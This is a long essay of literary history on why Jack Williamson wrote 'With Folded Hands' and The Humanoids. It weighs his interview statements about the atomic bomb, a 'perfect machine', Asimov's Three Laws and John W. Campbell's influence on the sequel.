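# Jack Williamson's own account of why he wrote the Humanoid stories

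## The Humanoid stories and the record of what Williamson said about them

Jack Williamson (1908–2006) was an American science fiction writer. He spent his first years on a ranch in Sonora, Mexico, and most of his later life in eastern New Mexico, where his family moved by covered wagon in 1915. *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction, published his story "The Metal Man" in December 1928, and he was still publishing novels in 2005. SF Encyclopedia's *Williamson, Jack* describes his sequence about the humanoids as his most famous and respected work. The humanoids are identical black robots that arrive on a planet, offer to do all the work, and leave its people with nothing to do.

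The humanoids keep people safe, as their maker intended, and this protection ruins the people. The machines neither rebel nor malfunction. In interviews he gave in his seventies, Williamson gave rather different reasons for imagining such machines. He spoke of the atomic bomb, a perfect machine, an overprotected childhood and society's hold on the individual. Judging these reasons requires some knowledge of the stories.

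### "With Folded Hands"

The first story, a novelette, appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, the leading American science fiction magazine, which John W. Campbell edited. Its central figure, Underhill, sells androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are big, clumsy household robots that clear the table before anyone has eaten. Underhill cannot make the payments on his bank loans. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a building that was not there the week before. A small black robot inside, one of the humanoids, greets him by name. He asks for the salesman and learns that the humanoids run the branch themselves. The robot offers him a free home trial and says it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

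At home his wife, Aurora, has taken in a penniless old lodger called Sledge, who says he comes from a planet named Wing IV, 109 light-years away. Underhill privately awards lodgers a point for every impossible thing they tell him, and Sledge earns a high score. Sledge says his field is "rhodomagnetics", a force that belongs to rhodium, ruthenium and palladium as ordinary magnetism belongs to iron, nickel and cobalt. He says its effects travel at infinite speed and that it can split most heavy atoms. Underhill hides his disbelief. The next morning a humanoid waiting in his office mentions that all the humanoids are limbs of one great brain on Wing IV and that they are rhodomagnetic, and Underhill realizes that Sledge was telling the truth.

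The humanoids then take over politely, by commercial means. One asks Underhill to sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. When he refuses, it tells him that he has no real choice. One of his salesmen phones to quit because his new humanoid has told him he need not work. A customer wants her money back for the android she bought last week. The bank, where the Institute has just made a very large deposit, calls in his loans. Driving home in a rage, Underhill runs a stop light, and a humanoid on loan to the police comes up to the car. It has no interest in punishing him, and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel.

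The humanoid justifies this ban, like everything else, by citing the Prime Directive, the one rule built into all humanoids. The rule, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm," appears on the shop window and on the name plate each robot wears. The traffic humanoid adds that they cannot injure a human being except to prevent a greater injury to another. The rule doesn't say what happens when its parts conflict, as when a man orders a humanoid to let him take a risk. In practice the humanoids put guarding first whenever it matters, so from the second day on their duty to obey is worth little to Underhill. When he says that he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself, the humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

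That evening a humanoid opens his kitchen door and reaches for his hat. Aurora has accepted the free trial, so she no longer has to cook, clean or mind the children. The humanoids gradually forbid anything that might endanger a person. They watch everything people do and do not allow suicide. People who resist go away for brain surgery and come back content.

Underhill turns to Sledge, who confesses that he made the humanoids. His discovery of rhodomagnetics on Wing IV had led to a war that destroyed the planet. In his grief he built machines to look after people, designed so that no human being could ever use them for his own ends. Because the safeguard worked, Sledge cannot correct them either, and he has been running from them for nearly fifty years. In the room over Underhill's garage, the two men finish a device to attack the central brain on Wing IV with a rhodomagnetic beam, but it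 fails. Sledge is by now gravely ill, and the humanoids take him into their care and operate. According to the plot outline in Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they tell Underhill afterwards that a brain tumour had made the old man believe he was their creator. Sledge remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy. A humanoid drives Underhill home. He sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

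Williamson prepared that last image with some care. In the opening pages Underhill whistles as he mends a sagging screen door with hammer and nails, and the reader learns that he once hoped to build fission power plants. He is struck by the scarred, strangely able hands of the old man, Sledge. The ending is as much about the loss of usefulness as the loss of liberty, and any account of why Williamson wrote the story has to allow for that.

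### The sequel

Campbell wanted more, and the magazine ran a three-part serial, "... And Searching Mind", from March to May 1948. Simon and Schuster published a revised version in 1949 as *The Humanoids*. The novel takes place some ninety years later on another planet, where a government physicist named Clay Forester is in charge of a secret rhodomagnetic weapon meant for a war with neighbouring worlds. The humanoids arrive first. They outmanoeuvre the aged world president, whose trusted military aide turns out to be a humanoid in disguise. They stop Forester's research as too dangerous, and they forbid tobacco, alcohol and cars or aircraft under human control. When Forester's wife complains of boredom, they give her euphoride, a drug that wipes out her memory and leaves her cheerful. Forester joins a group of outcasts who have psi powers, supposed mental abilities such as telepathy and teleportation,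 which the humanoids lack. One of them, a young girl named Jane Carter, can teleport herself and others across interstellar distances. She and Forester set out for Wing IV to change the Prime Directive at its source in the central brain. The humanoids' inventor is called Sledge in the novelette and Mansfield in the book, and Williamson did not explain the change.

In 1980 Avon published the two works together in a paperback titled *The Humanoids*. Williamson published a second sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, the same year, shortly before he gave the interviews in which he explained the stories.

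### The statements in order of date

Only one comment on the story's meaning certainly dates from 1947. It appeared under the title in Astounding Science Fiction: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" Campbell, the magazine's editor, most likely wrote it. Any reader at the time could plainly see the idea of ruinous protection, but the line is evidence of how the magazine wanted the story taken, not of why Williamson wrote it.

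Ten years later Williamson published an essay in the same magazine. Author Wars' *Science Fiction in a Robot's Eye* lists a reprint of it alongside the Humanoid stories in a 2010 collection, but the essay's title and its place in that collection are not enough to show that Williamson discusses the humanoids in it.

The fan historian Moskowitz (1967) gives no motive for "With Folded Hands" in his chapter on Williamson in *Seekers of Tomorrow*, first published in 1966. The chapter was a likelier place for an early explanation, since Moskowitz says in his introduction that he got most of his biographical material directly from the writers, in interviews and letters. He quotes Williamson on what he learned from an older collaborator, the physician Miles Breuer, and on the psychoanalysis he underwent, with interruptions, between 1936 and 1941. He discusses "With Folded Hands" only briefly, calling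 it one of the grimmest of horror stories and a landmark, and offering it as proof of how well Williamson adapted to a changing market. He also describes the Sonora ranch, with its scorpions and mountain lions, but doesn't connect it to the robots.

Moskowitz may have left out the childhood explanation because he never asked about it. He was more interested in influence and technique than in meaning, and he had more than twenty writers to cover. But the omission makes it likely that the explanation was not yet a familiar part of the story Williamson told about himself in the early 1960s, because Moskowitz was collecting facts about his childhood and psychoanalysis and would have had good reason to use it.

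In the next interview, *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* (Truesdale, 1976), neither man brought up the humanoids either. They talked at a convention in Minneapolis that April about awards, criticism and James Joyce, among other subjects. Williamson did say that science fiction had lost its faith in technology and the future over the years, and that he hoped this would be reversed. In a later introduction to the interview, Truesdale called freedom against social control a major theme of Williamson's work and gave "With Folded Hands" as the example, but those are Truesdale's words, not Williamson's.

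In 1977, thirty years after he invented the humanoids, Williamson published an essay on the subject. It is his earliest known piece devoted entirely to them. Author Wars' *Me & My Humanoids* lists it in the programme book of that year's World Science Fiction Convention and in a late anniversary collection of his work. Author Wars' *Me and My Humanoids* lists it in the 1980 Avon paperback and a book club edition of the same volume. The two listings give slightly different titles and different years, so the 1980 text may be a revision rather than a reprint.

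In the interview *Wonder's Child*, held at the World Fantasy Convention in Chicago on 30 October 1983, Tibbetts asked Williamson about the "oncoming mechanization of man". Williamson replied that the humanoids seemed to him a sort of metaphor for society. He also said that the novelette had made its point more effectively than the novel. The interview shares its title with Williamson's autobiography, which he told Tibbetts was finished and should be out the following May. *Wonder's Child: My Life in Science Fiction* was published in 1984, won a Hugo Award in 1985, and had an expanded edition in 2005.

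*An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) contains Williamson's fullest account. It is a long exchange drawn from several conversations at his home in Portales, New Mexico. Although *Science Fiction Studies* published it in July 1991, the conversations took place in the mid-1980s, so they belong with the Tibbetts interview and the autobiography and should not count as a later change of mind. Williamson spoke to McCaffery about the bomb, the perfect machine and his mother's fears for him as a small child.

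The 2010 collection includes an afterword in which Williamson recalled the genesis of its stories, according to Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind*. He wrote it no later than November 2006, when he died. If he ever gave a fuller or different explanation, it is probably in this afterword, the 1977 essay or the autobiography. Readers can check his explanations word for word in the two interviews, which are online at length.

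### Thirty years of hindsight

Williamson's earliest dated explanation came three decades after the novelette, and his most detailed ones came nearly four decades after it, so the most obvious concern is his memory. It seems to have been good, though not exact. He told Truesdale that he guessed he was seventeen when he first saw *Amazing Stories*, but he would have been eighteen if his first issue was March 1927, as Moskowitz says. Errors that small hardly matter to a question about motives.

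It matters more that Williamson had become a literary scholar in the meantime. In 1947 he was a magazine writer not long out of the army. By the time he talked to McCaffery, he had a doctorate in English, had taught literature for some twenty years, and had written a dissertation on H. G. Wells. He told McCaffery that the dissertation traced how Wells's psychological development showed in his fiction, and that he was certain similar patterns could be found in most writers. A man who reads other authors that way will eventually read himself the same way. The pattern he finds may be real, or it may be something his training equipped him to see that had little to do with why he wrote.

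Interviewers also suggested ideas to him. McCaffery proposed that the story contained a child's rebellion against a protecting mother, and Williamson agreed and elaborated. Elsewhere in the same conversations, McCaffery suggested a sexual reading of a different novel, *Bright New Universe*. Williamson said that it struck him "right now as probably true", and admitted that part of the idea had never occurred to him before McCaffery raised it. His answer was candid and shows how readily he would take up a reading on the spot. Tibbetts had likewise asked about mechanization before Williamson made his remark about society, though the metaphor was Williamson's own.

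None of this makes the explanations false. Only Williamson could report what he had been thinking, and with McCaffery he carefully separated the notion he was "consciously working on" in the 1940s from what he recognised only on looking back much later. For the conscious notion, he pointed to an abandoned story fragment and his planning notes for the novelette. That account deserves more trust than his later insight into his own unconscious because it is tied to working papers, though he was honest about both.

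## The atomic bomb and the idea of a perfect machine

McCaffery asked Williamson where the fear of benevolent machines in "With Folded Hands" had come from. Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the bomb had newly cast its "shadow" on science fiction and Americans in general were starting to worry about it. He said the story grew out of a common feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" could still end in disaster.

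The idea for the Humanoid stories came from a fragment Williamson had once worked on, about an astronaut who travels with a robot. The robot was plainly the better traveller, since gravity, extreme temperatures and radiation did it no harm. Looking at the fragment, Williamson sensed how inferior people are, in many ways, to the machines they make. He called this recognition the essence of the story, and wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

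The fragment, as he described it, contains nothing destructive, and an astronaut might welcome such a companion. The disaster in the stories, and the good intentions that lead to it, reflect the post-war mood. Williamson brought up the bomb himself; McCaffery had asked only about well-meaning machines and governments. But Williamson gave no date for the fragment, so his sense of human inferiority may predate Hiroshima. On his account, the bomb gave him a reason to think that a superior robot might be a calamity, but it was not the source of the robot itself.

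### What became of the astronaut

The astronaut and his robot seem to have carried over into the published story. After the war on Wing IV, Sledge fled with his best machines to an island continent where everyone had died. He landed on a plain of clinkers and poisonous mud among new volcanoes. He stayed aboard his ship until the first shielded laboratory was ready, and wore armour and breathing masks, but still fell desperately ill. He tells Underhill that the machines "were at home there". Radiation did not hurt them, and they had no emotions, so the place could not depress them. He built the first humanoid there.

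The scene of a man in protective clothing on a deadly surface, with robots that need none, closely resembles the one Williamson described nearly forty years later. The plot did not need it, because Sledge only had to hide from the politicians who wanted his machines for war. Williamson's memory of the story may have influenced his memory of the fragment, but the simpler explanation is that he reused the fragment's scene in the story.

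The humanoid that stops Underhill for running a light makes the same comparison between bodies. It says it is superior because it is metal and plastic while he is mostly water, and because it draws its energy from atomic fission instead of oxidation. It mentions the shared brain on Wing IV, which never sleeps or forgets, only after these physical differences.

The account also fits the way Williamson said he worked. He told McCaffery that he needed the theme first, "not the story to state the theme", and then built a narrative out of whatever appealed to his imagination. He would write a few pages, or a few chapters of a novel, and stop to make sure he understood what they implied. His story "Breakdown" began with Oswald Spengler's and Arnold Toynbee's theories about the rise and decline of civilizations. He also regularly drew on unfinished manuscripts. Two of these, each about a hundred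 pages long, became collaborations. One that stalled in the early 1940s became *Star Bridge*, with James Gunn, and another about colonizing the ocean became *Undersea Quest*, with Frederik Pohl.

The Humanoid stories do not quite follow this method, since a scene came before the theme. Perhaps the astronaut story went nowhere because it had no theme yet. Williamson also said that his feelings mattered more than his thoughts while he was writing, so the sentence in his notes shows where he started but may not cover everything he ended up with.

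### How a perfect machine could be destructive

The sentence in the notes leaves out the steps. The plot suggests these:

1. Machines surpass people at everything people do.
2. The machines carry out a good purpose without fail.
3. So people have nothing left to do or to choose.

"Destructive" must refer to that last loss, because the humanoids kill nobody in Two Rivers.

The clearest case of the first step is Underhill's daughter Gay, who is eleven and wants to be a great musician. The humanoids let her keep her violin but replace her teachers, and she does very well. Then one evening she tells her father that she is giving up, because however hard she tries, she could never be as good as they are. Their superiority alone is enough to make her quit, though I find it hard to call the episode wholly convincing.

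Gay's human teachers presumably also played better than she did, and people still run although horses are faster. Her loss is real because she wanted to be great, and greatness depends on comparison. Her father, who whistles while he mends a screen door, does not need to be the best carpenter in town, so the humanoids have to take away his tools to spoil his pleasure.

Sledge tells Underhill that the humanoids apply what they know perfectly but are not creative, so a weapon that works on a new principle ought to catch them unprepared. He is partly right, since people can still invent things the humanoids need, but they have known about the weapon all along. They let him finish it because they want the process for their power plants, which will eventually run short of heavy metals. Then they make him useless by removing his scientific knowledge along with his memories, because a capable scientist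 is dangerous.

The second step depends on the meaning of "perfect". The humanoids hardly ever fail as guards. They keep Aurora out of the kitchen and take away her needles, her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and then her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. When Underhill bitterly suggests wooden blocks for his son, a humanoid objects because of the risk of splinters. But the humanoids also promise happiness, and Aurora is soon in tears, so they are failing her by their own standard. Their remedies for unhappiness include drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery.

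One could reply that such a machine is not perfect. Sledge says he never meant the Prime Directive to apply so thoroughly, and he wanted to change it so that people could risk their lives if they pleased and take the consequences. A humanoid under the amended rule would surely be a better machine. If so, the theme in Williamson's notes is too broad, and the problem is a badly drafted rule.

Williamson also made the Directive impossible to correct. Sledge had a good reason for preventing changes, since he designed the central brain to defend the Directive against human selfishness. When he went into the brain's tower to change the relays, the machines overrode an order he had built in for his own protection and put him off the planet. The humanoids are a catastrophe rather than a nuisance because nobody can correct the bad rule they follow.

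The same issue of Astounding Science Fiction opened with an editorial about Teflon, headed "Too Perfect Plastic". Teflon resists nearly every chemical, which had made it useful to the builders of the atomic bomb but also meant that nobody could dissolve it into a varnish or mould it easily. The parallel with Sledge's central brain is close, but if anyone intended it, it was the editor, so it is not evidence of what Williamson had in mind.

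The conclusion that people have nothing left to do or choose rests largely on what Sledge saw when he toured Wing IV. He made the tour after a man crossed burning lava to kill him, because he wanted to know why anyone would hate him so much. He found people sitting with idle hands. The humanoids had banned most active sports, and science too, since laboratories can produce new dangers. Scholarship was merely unnecessary, because the humanoids could answer any question. People could still play cards or walk in the park under supervision, but Sledge dismisses these activities as futile and calls the people's condition worse than war or death. Readers who enjoy such pastimes may disagree, and Williamson offers little argument to persuade them. The claim is forceful because it comes from Sledge, who has seen most of a planet die.

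### The bomb inside the story

The comparison with the atomic bomb looks weak at first, because a bomb is made to kill people and a humanoid is made to help them. Their dangers are also nearly opposite, since a bomb is dangerous because someone may decide to use it, while a humanoid is dangerous because no one has any say over what it does.

Sledge's history connects them. He was a young instructor in atomic theory at a small college when the military gave him a grant for pure research on the forces that bind atomic nuclei. The military let him publish the result, a few pages of difficult mathematics that looked harmless. The next year he discovered what it meant, but a reprint had already appeared abroad, and other physicists had probably made the same discovery.

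The war that followed probably began by mistake. An experiment detonated a deposit of heavy ore in one country, and its surviving forces struck back at enemies who had not attacked them. The new beams could split the silver coins in a man's pocket or the iodine in his thyroid gland. Sledge says the old plutonium bombs seemed pretty harmless beside them. The war killed most of the life on the planet in less than a year.

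This is the feeling Williamson described to McCaffery, of good intentions and disastrous results, and he used it twice. Innocent research leads to the war, and then the attempt to cure war leads to the humanoids. By then Sledge has lost his faith in people, and the politicians and soldiers who want unrestricted machines for looting other planets suggest that his distrust has some basis. The humanoids are a poor symbol of the bomb because Sledge builds them after a weapon of that kind has destroyed his trust in everybody else. They do resemble it in one way, since he cannot take back either invention.

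The device in the garage apartment is also a bomb. It would turn the hydrogen in the seas of Wing IV into helium, as stars do, and astronomers in Underhill's world would see the flash a century later. Williamson published this more than five years before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. Sledge, who built the humanoids out of guilt over a ruined planet, now proposes to blow up the same planet on purpose. The humanoids take over his weapon as a power source so they can serve people "on every world of every star". Peaceful atomic energy turns out no better than atomic weapons in the story, since the humanoids run on fission plants, which Underhill once dreamed of building.

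### Other stories after Hiroshima

Other writers were working with similar material. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, surveyed the science fiction that followed Hiroshima, much of it from Campbell's magazine, and found many stories about an imminent nuclear war. He mentions Williamson only in passing, as an adventure writer who changed his style, and does not discuss the humanoids, but some of the stories he describes resemble Sledge's history. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Memorial" (April 1946), published fifteen months before "With Folded Hands", a well-meaning physicist sets off an enormous explosion, hoping that the radioactive pit will stand as a permanent warning against nuclear war. The explosion provokes a mistaken retaliatory war that destroys all life on Earth.

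Berger complains that many of these writers treated the bomb as the technical problem of defending against an irresistible weapon, when keeping the peace was a political problem. They despised politicians and put their hopes in devices. In George O. Smith's "The Answer" (February 1947), the United Nations defeats a dictator with a worldwide letter-writing campaign. The letter paper contains plutonium, and the pile explodes once the dictator's officials have filed enough of it. Sledge thinks in much the same way and answers the problem of war with a machine. In Williamson's story the machine works, and he goes on to show how it affects daily life, including cooking and a violin lesson.

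Campbell prized that interest in consequences. In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that includes the novelette, Moskowitz (1966) quotes a 1946 preface in which Campbell distinguished modern science fiction from the older kind. Campbell said that the modern writer predicts atomic weapons but is mainly interested in what they will do to political, economic and cultural life.

None of this strictly required Hiroshima. Berger points out that Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (May 1941) had already suggested that perhaps only worldwide military rule could keep the peace once nuclear weapons existed. Sledge's exchange of freedom for safety had therefore appeared in the magazine six years before he did. The novelette's date makes Williamson's explanation plausible, but it cannot show that he needed the real bomb to think of the story. Better evidence for his explanation is how much of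 Sledge's history consists of fission, radioactive dust and a physicist's guilt.

### Whether Williamson feared technology

In interviews Williamson sounded like a supporter of technology, though a reader who knew only this story would probably think he opposed it. He told Truesdale in 1976 that people could no longer live without technology, and were more likely to save themselves by using it "in a fruitful, sane way" than by giving it up. He was then writing a newspaper column in which he tried to forecast the next hundred years. He aimed to end each column on an optimistic note, and admitted that this was sometimes pretty difficult.

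Williamson was more combative with McCaffery. He called any utopia without technology wrongheaded. He thought the New Wave, the experimental science fiction of the 1960s, came from a terror of technology and an ignorance of science. He granted that every advance does harm. People who learned to make fire burned down forests, and forest fires have hurt more people than accidents in nuclear laboratories. But advances had also let more people live, and nobody would willingly give up antibiotics or even the power of the atom. He still feared nuclear war, because people had inherited aggressive instincts from evolution and could now act on them with far worse weapons.

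This is an odd position for Williamson to take. Sledge held roughly the same belief, that the trouble lies in people, when he started to build the humanoids. The humanoids are the disaster in the stories even though they have no aggressive instincts.

Perhaps Williamson had changed his mind, and in 1947 shared a fear that he later thought excessive. He told McCaffery that his view of technology had changed since the 1920s and 1930s, as everyone's had, and that people had probably lost too much of the old optimism. But he never disowned the story in these interviews. He called it his favourite and said it seemed to have come out exactly as he wanted. When McCaffery suggested that technology in *The Humanoids* advances too fast for people to keep up, and asked whether this was still his view, Williamson answered "Basically", and repeated that the pessimism might have gone too far.

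Williamson did not think of a story as a forecast. He said a writer may choose the least probable event over the most probable one because he wants the unexpected. Working from a theme must encourage this, since the writer can push a single idea as far as it will go.

"With Folded Hands" is also less hostile to technology than it looks. Underhill trained as an engineer, and Sledge is a physicist who builds machines. Their refuge is a shabby apartment where they work with a lathe, a drill and a vise, and where Underhill takes comfort in a door he can open himself. The big, stupid androids he sells are harmless. Williamson said in both interviews that people are stuck with technology and must work out how to use it. That advice comes too late for Underhill once he meets a humanoid, because nobody can use one in that sense.

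## The robot fiction of the 1940s and the editor's part in the sequel

Readers often assume that Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" partly to answer the optimistic robot fiction of the 1940s, especially Isaac Asimov's, though he did not mention this reason to McCaffery. The idea is attractive because both men wrote for the same magazine and gave their robots similar rules.

Williamson had plenty of optimism to answer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* describes the earliest magazine stories as ambivalent. In Harl Vincent's "Rex" (June 1934), a robot takes over the world and is about to remake people in the image of robots when his regime falls. By the end of the 1930s, most writers were on the robots' side. A man marries an ideal mechanical woman in Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (December 1938). The robots in Clifford Simak's *City* stories, which began in 1944, are perfect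 valets who outlive the human race. In Asimov's "Evidence" (September 1946), a robot politician must convince voters that he is human to win an election, and then does the job far better than the man he replaces.

But doubts about helpful machines were older than Asimov's career. David H. Keller's "The Psychophonic Nurse" is about a cooperative mechanical nurse that proves no substitute for a mother's love. *Amazing Stories* printed it in November 1928, a month before it printed Williamson's first story. Williamson was reading the magazine eagerly at the time, so nearly twenty years before he wrote about Underhill's family, he had very likely come across a well-meaning robot that was bad for a family.

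### The Three Laws and the Prime Directive

The robots in Asimov's stories follow the Three Laws of Robotics. According to Silverberg (2015), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, Asimov devised them in December 1940 from a more general version that Campbell had suggested, and spelled them out in "Runaround", published in 1942. Asimov dedicated *I, Robot*, his 1950 collection, to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots". In paraphrase, the laws are:

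1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Stoddard (2006) argues in *Perfect Servants* that Williamson's Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm," makes the same basic points as Asimov's Laws more briefly. He is nearly right about the duty to prevent harm. The First Law forbids a robot to stand by while a person comes to harm, which is the same duty as "Guard Men from Harm", and this duty causes the trouble. If a robot only had to avoid injuring people, it could leave Underhill alone with his car. Because it must also prevent harm, it has to decide how much danger justifies interfering, and neither rule sets a threshold.

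The Directive does not expressly forbid a humanoid to injure anyone. The closest the story comes to Asimov's First Law is the traffic humanoid's remark about injury, which, unlike Asimov's law, allows a humanoid to injure one person to prevent a greater injury to another.

The two rules look quite different on obedience, because Asimov ranks preventing harm above obeying and the Directive has no ranking. But the humanoids already behave as if they had Asimov's ranking, so adding it would not have saved Underhill. If he ordered an Asimov robot to let him drive, the First Law would override the Second because driving is dangerous, and a robot that took the laws literally would have to keep him away from the wheel. Underhill would need the opposite ranking, with obedience at the top, but a general could then order the humanoids to loot another planet, which Sledge was trying to prevent.

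People in Asimov's stories, then, seem to be protected mainly because his robots have a less demanding idea of harm. Asimov knew this was a weak point. In "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), a research station uses some robots whose First Law omits the duty to prevent harm, because ordinary robots kept dragging scientists out of harmless doses of radiation. A humanoid would do the same. Asimov treats the behaviour as a nuisance at work and builds his plot on the attempt to remove it, while Williamson imagines a whole society living under it. The stories appeared four months apart, so Williamson may well have finished his before he could read Asimov's.

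The Directive has no clause about self-preservation, but Stoddard points out that the humanoids protect themselves anyway, because otherwise they could not serve, obey or guard anyone. This makes them harder to stop than Asimov's robots. An Asimov robot puts its own survival last, so a man could normally order it to walk into a furnace. For a humanoid, survival is part of guarding people and has the same priority. Sledge's orders therefore have no effect when he tries to change the central brain.

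### Was Williamson answering Asimov?

Stoddard calls "With Folded Hands" a "cautionary response" to the hope that robots would look after people better than people could. He returned to the subject in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an essay for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018. He describes science fiction as a kind of dialogue in which writers comment on one another's stories. By 1947, he says, Astounding Science Fiction had made the benevolent robot familiar, and Asimov had stated his laws there five years earlier. Williamson looked at Asimov's vision "from a different angle" rather than going back to the older monster that turns on its maker.

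This describes well how the stories fit together, but it explains less well why Williamson wrote his. Stoddard's main example of Asimov's optimism in the 2006 essay is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In it, giant computers run the world economy and quietly weaken the executives who oppose them, because the computers' survival is best for humanity. This is the story in the book closest to Williamson's, but it first appeared in 1950, so he cannot have been answering it in 1947.

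Asimov claimed that he invented his laws of robotics in response to a "Frankenstein complex", a fear that robots would destroy their creators. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little evidence of that fear in the robot stories published around 1940. A writer who says he was reacting against other people's fiction may therefore describe that fiction wrongly, and Williamson did not even tell his interviewers that he was reacting against it.

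Other critics make more modest comparisons. Publishers Weekly's anthology review, *Robots Through the Ages*, predicts that Williamson's story will especially grip today's readers if they know the Three Laws. Brin, in *Jack Williamson*, contrasts the humanoids with the blood-soaked villains of films and thrillers, which are almost the opposite of Asimov's robots. The Encyclopedia links the story to a new suspicion of technology that the atomic bomb provoked after 1945, which is close to Williamson's own explanation. It gives Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" as another example, so on this view Asimov was changing direction at the same time.

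Williamson did not mention Asimov when he traced the story to the bomb and the astronaut fragment. Elsewhere in his conversations with McCaffery, he mentioned Asimov only to praise him, along with Aldous Huxley, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for living up to science fiction's reputation for accurate forecasts. In 1976 he had told Truesdale that Asimov, Campbell and several others were "alert to the useful possibilities of science", but added that they did not write "unadulterated optimism", which would not sell. These remarks fit poorly with the idea that Williamson saw Asimov as a naive optimist and set out to correct him.

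Williamson also readily acknowledged his influences. He told McCaffery that his first story imitated the fantasy writer A. Merritt, that his best-known character came from Shakespeare's Falstaff, and that a book about the American frontier had led to one of his series with Frederik Pohl. He would have had no obvious reason to hide it if he had thought of "With Folded Hands" as a reply to Asimov.

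Williamson's silence is not conclusive, because none of the three interviewers asked him about Asimov's robots. He regularly sold stories to Campbell and had met many of Campbell's other writers, so he almost certainly knew the Three Laws, and some of their wording may have stayed with him. He may have said in his essays or autobiography that he was responding to them, but Stoddard quotes neither to support his case. Critics infer that Williamson was reacting against Asimov, and this explains the story's place in the magazine better than it explains why he wrote it.

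### Campbell's suggestion

Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" "without consultation with Campbell at all", although Campbell had helped to create the Three Laws and would have been the natural person to request a story that tested them. He remembered Campbell as strongly committed to science fiction with a generally positive attitude toward technology and the future. Campbell liked the story and bought it anyway, so he was evidently willing to accept a good story that contradicted his optimism.

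Campbell had much more to do with the sequel. He used to write his authors long letters full of specific criticism and suggestions. Williamson had once brought him an idea for a series about engineers who make new planets habitable, and Campbell proposed that some of the planets should consist of antimatter. He followed up with letters about how antimatter would behave, and the result was Williamson's "Seetee" stories. When Campbell asked for more about the humanoids, he again supplied what he considered a scientific idea. He told Williamson to look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was studying psi powers at Duke University.

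Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was, for a few days, "halfway persuaded" that psi powers might be real and have practical uses. The idea would have appealed to Campbell because "With Folded Hands" depends on machines that surpass people at practically everything, and psi powers would give people an ability the machines lacked.

Williamson planned to take this advantage away. He began the novel partly convinced that nothing could destroy a perfect machine. In his original plan, the humanoids would learn the psi powers Campbell had suggested and complete their victory by using them to brainwash people totally. The book would end tragically, told from the viewpoint of people who believed they were happy only because the humanoids had made them believe it.

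### Who wins in *The Humanoids*

Some accounts of the novel say that psi powers defeat the humanoids. McCaffery assumed this when he asked whether Campbell had inspired the ending, and Williamson began his answer with "Yes" and credited Campbell with "the idea of that conclusion". Williamson was probably agreeing only that the psi powers were Campbell's idea, since he went on at once to describe his plan for the humanoids to win.

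The humanoids also win in the published book. Clay Forester, the physicist, discovers that psi powers depend on a force associated with platinum, much as rhodomagnetism is associated with rhodium. The humanoids have discovered it too, with the help of Frank Ironsmith, a clerk from Forester's observatory who has joined them. On Wing IV they are finishing a second brain, built of platinum relays, that will let them control this force. Forester learns to rearrange matter with his mind, and he and Jane Carter try repeatedly to destroy the new brain. They fail, and he finds that his powers do not work for hateful or destructive purposes.

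Mansfield, the humanoids' inventor, then kindly explains to Forester why he should stop fighting. Forester is still not convinced, so the humanoids brainwash him. When he wakes, thirty years have passed and he no longer sees any reason to resist. Mark White, who used to lead the rebels, is now as enthusiastic about the humanoids as Forester is. Jane is about to leave for the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets where people and humanoids can settle. Williamson described the outcome to Tibbetts in much the same way, saying the humanoids intended to extend their Prime Directive to other galaxies.

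Most of what Williamson had planned is therefore in the book, including the contented victim at the end. Yet he told McCaffery that he saw reviews from probably fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He was surely exaggerating, but later readers have disagreed as much as he suggests. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* finds "a more hopeful complexion" in the novel than in the novelette. The Encyclopedia says Williamson "relented somewhat". Stoddard cannot tell whether Williamson's endorsement of the humanoids is serious or grimly ironic, like the end of George Orwell's *1984*.

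The viewpoint is part of the difficulty. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill still has his own mind when he visits Sledge after the old man's operation, so he can see what Sledge has lost. By the end of the novel, the humanoids have altered Forester, and the people around him agree with him. A reader who suspects that their happiness is false has to trust the earlier Forester over the present one.

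The limit on Forester's powers makes this harder. If psi powers do not work for hateful purposes, his failure looks like a sign that he was wrong to fight. The humanoids could be lying about almost anything else, but Forester discovers this limit through his own failures. People also seem to gain a good deal from the humanoids' victory, including an end to the threat of war and a chance to settle another galaxy. These gains are confusing in a story meant as a tragedy.

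Campbell's part in this is unclear. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that he may have proposed the ending, which would explain why it seems friendlier to technology than the first story. But Williamson called it "my ending" when he said it had gone wrong. The newspapers were presumably reviewing the book, and he could have made the tragedy plainer when he revised the serial. Perhaps he did not yet see the problem, or was half persuaded by the hopeful version, as he had been by Rhine.

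Williamson's opinion of the ending varied. He told Tibbetts, who had just called the novel one of the greats, that it was ambiguous but that "ambiguity is not really bad, I think". He was blunter with McCaffery, calling the ending "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

### *The Humanoid Touch* and Williamson's favourite

Williamson told McCaffery that thirty years later, in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), he had "tried to work out an alternative". He said this right after complaining about the ending of *The Humanoids*, so he most likely meant a different outcome to the conflict between people and the machines, one that readers could not interpret in so many ways.

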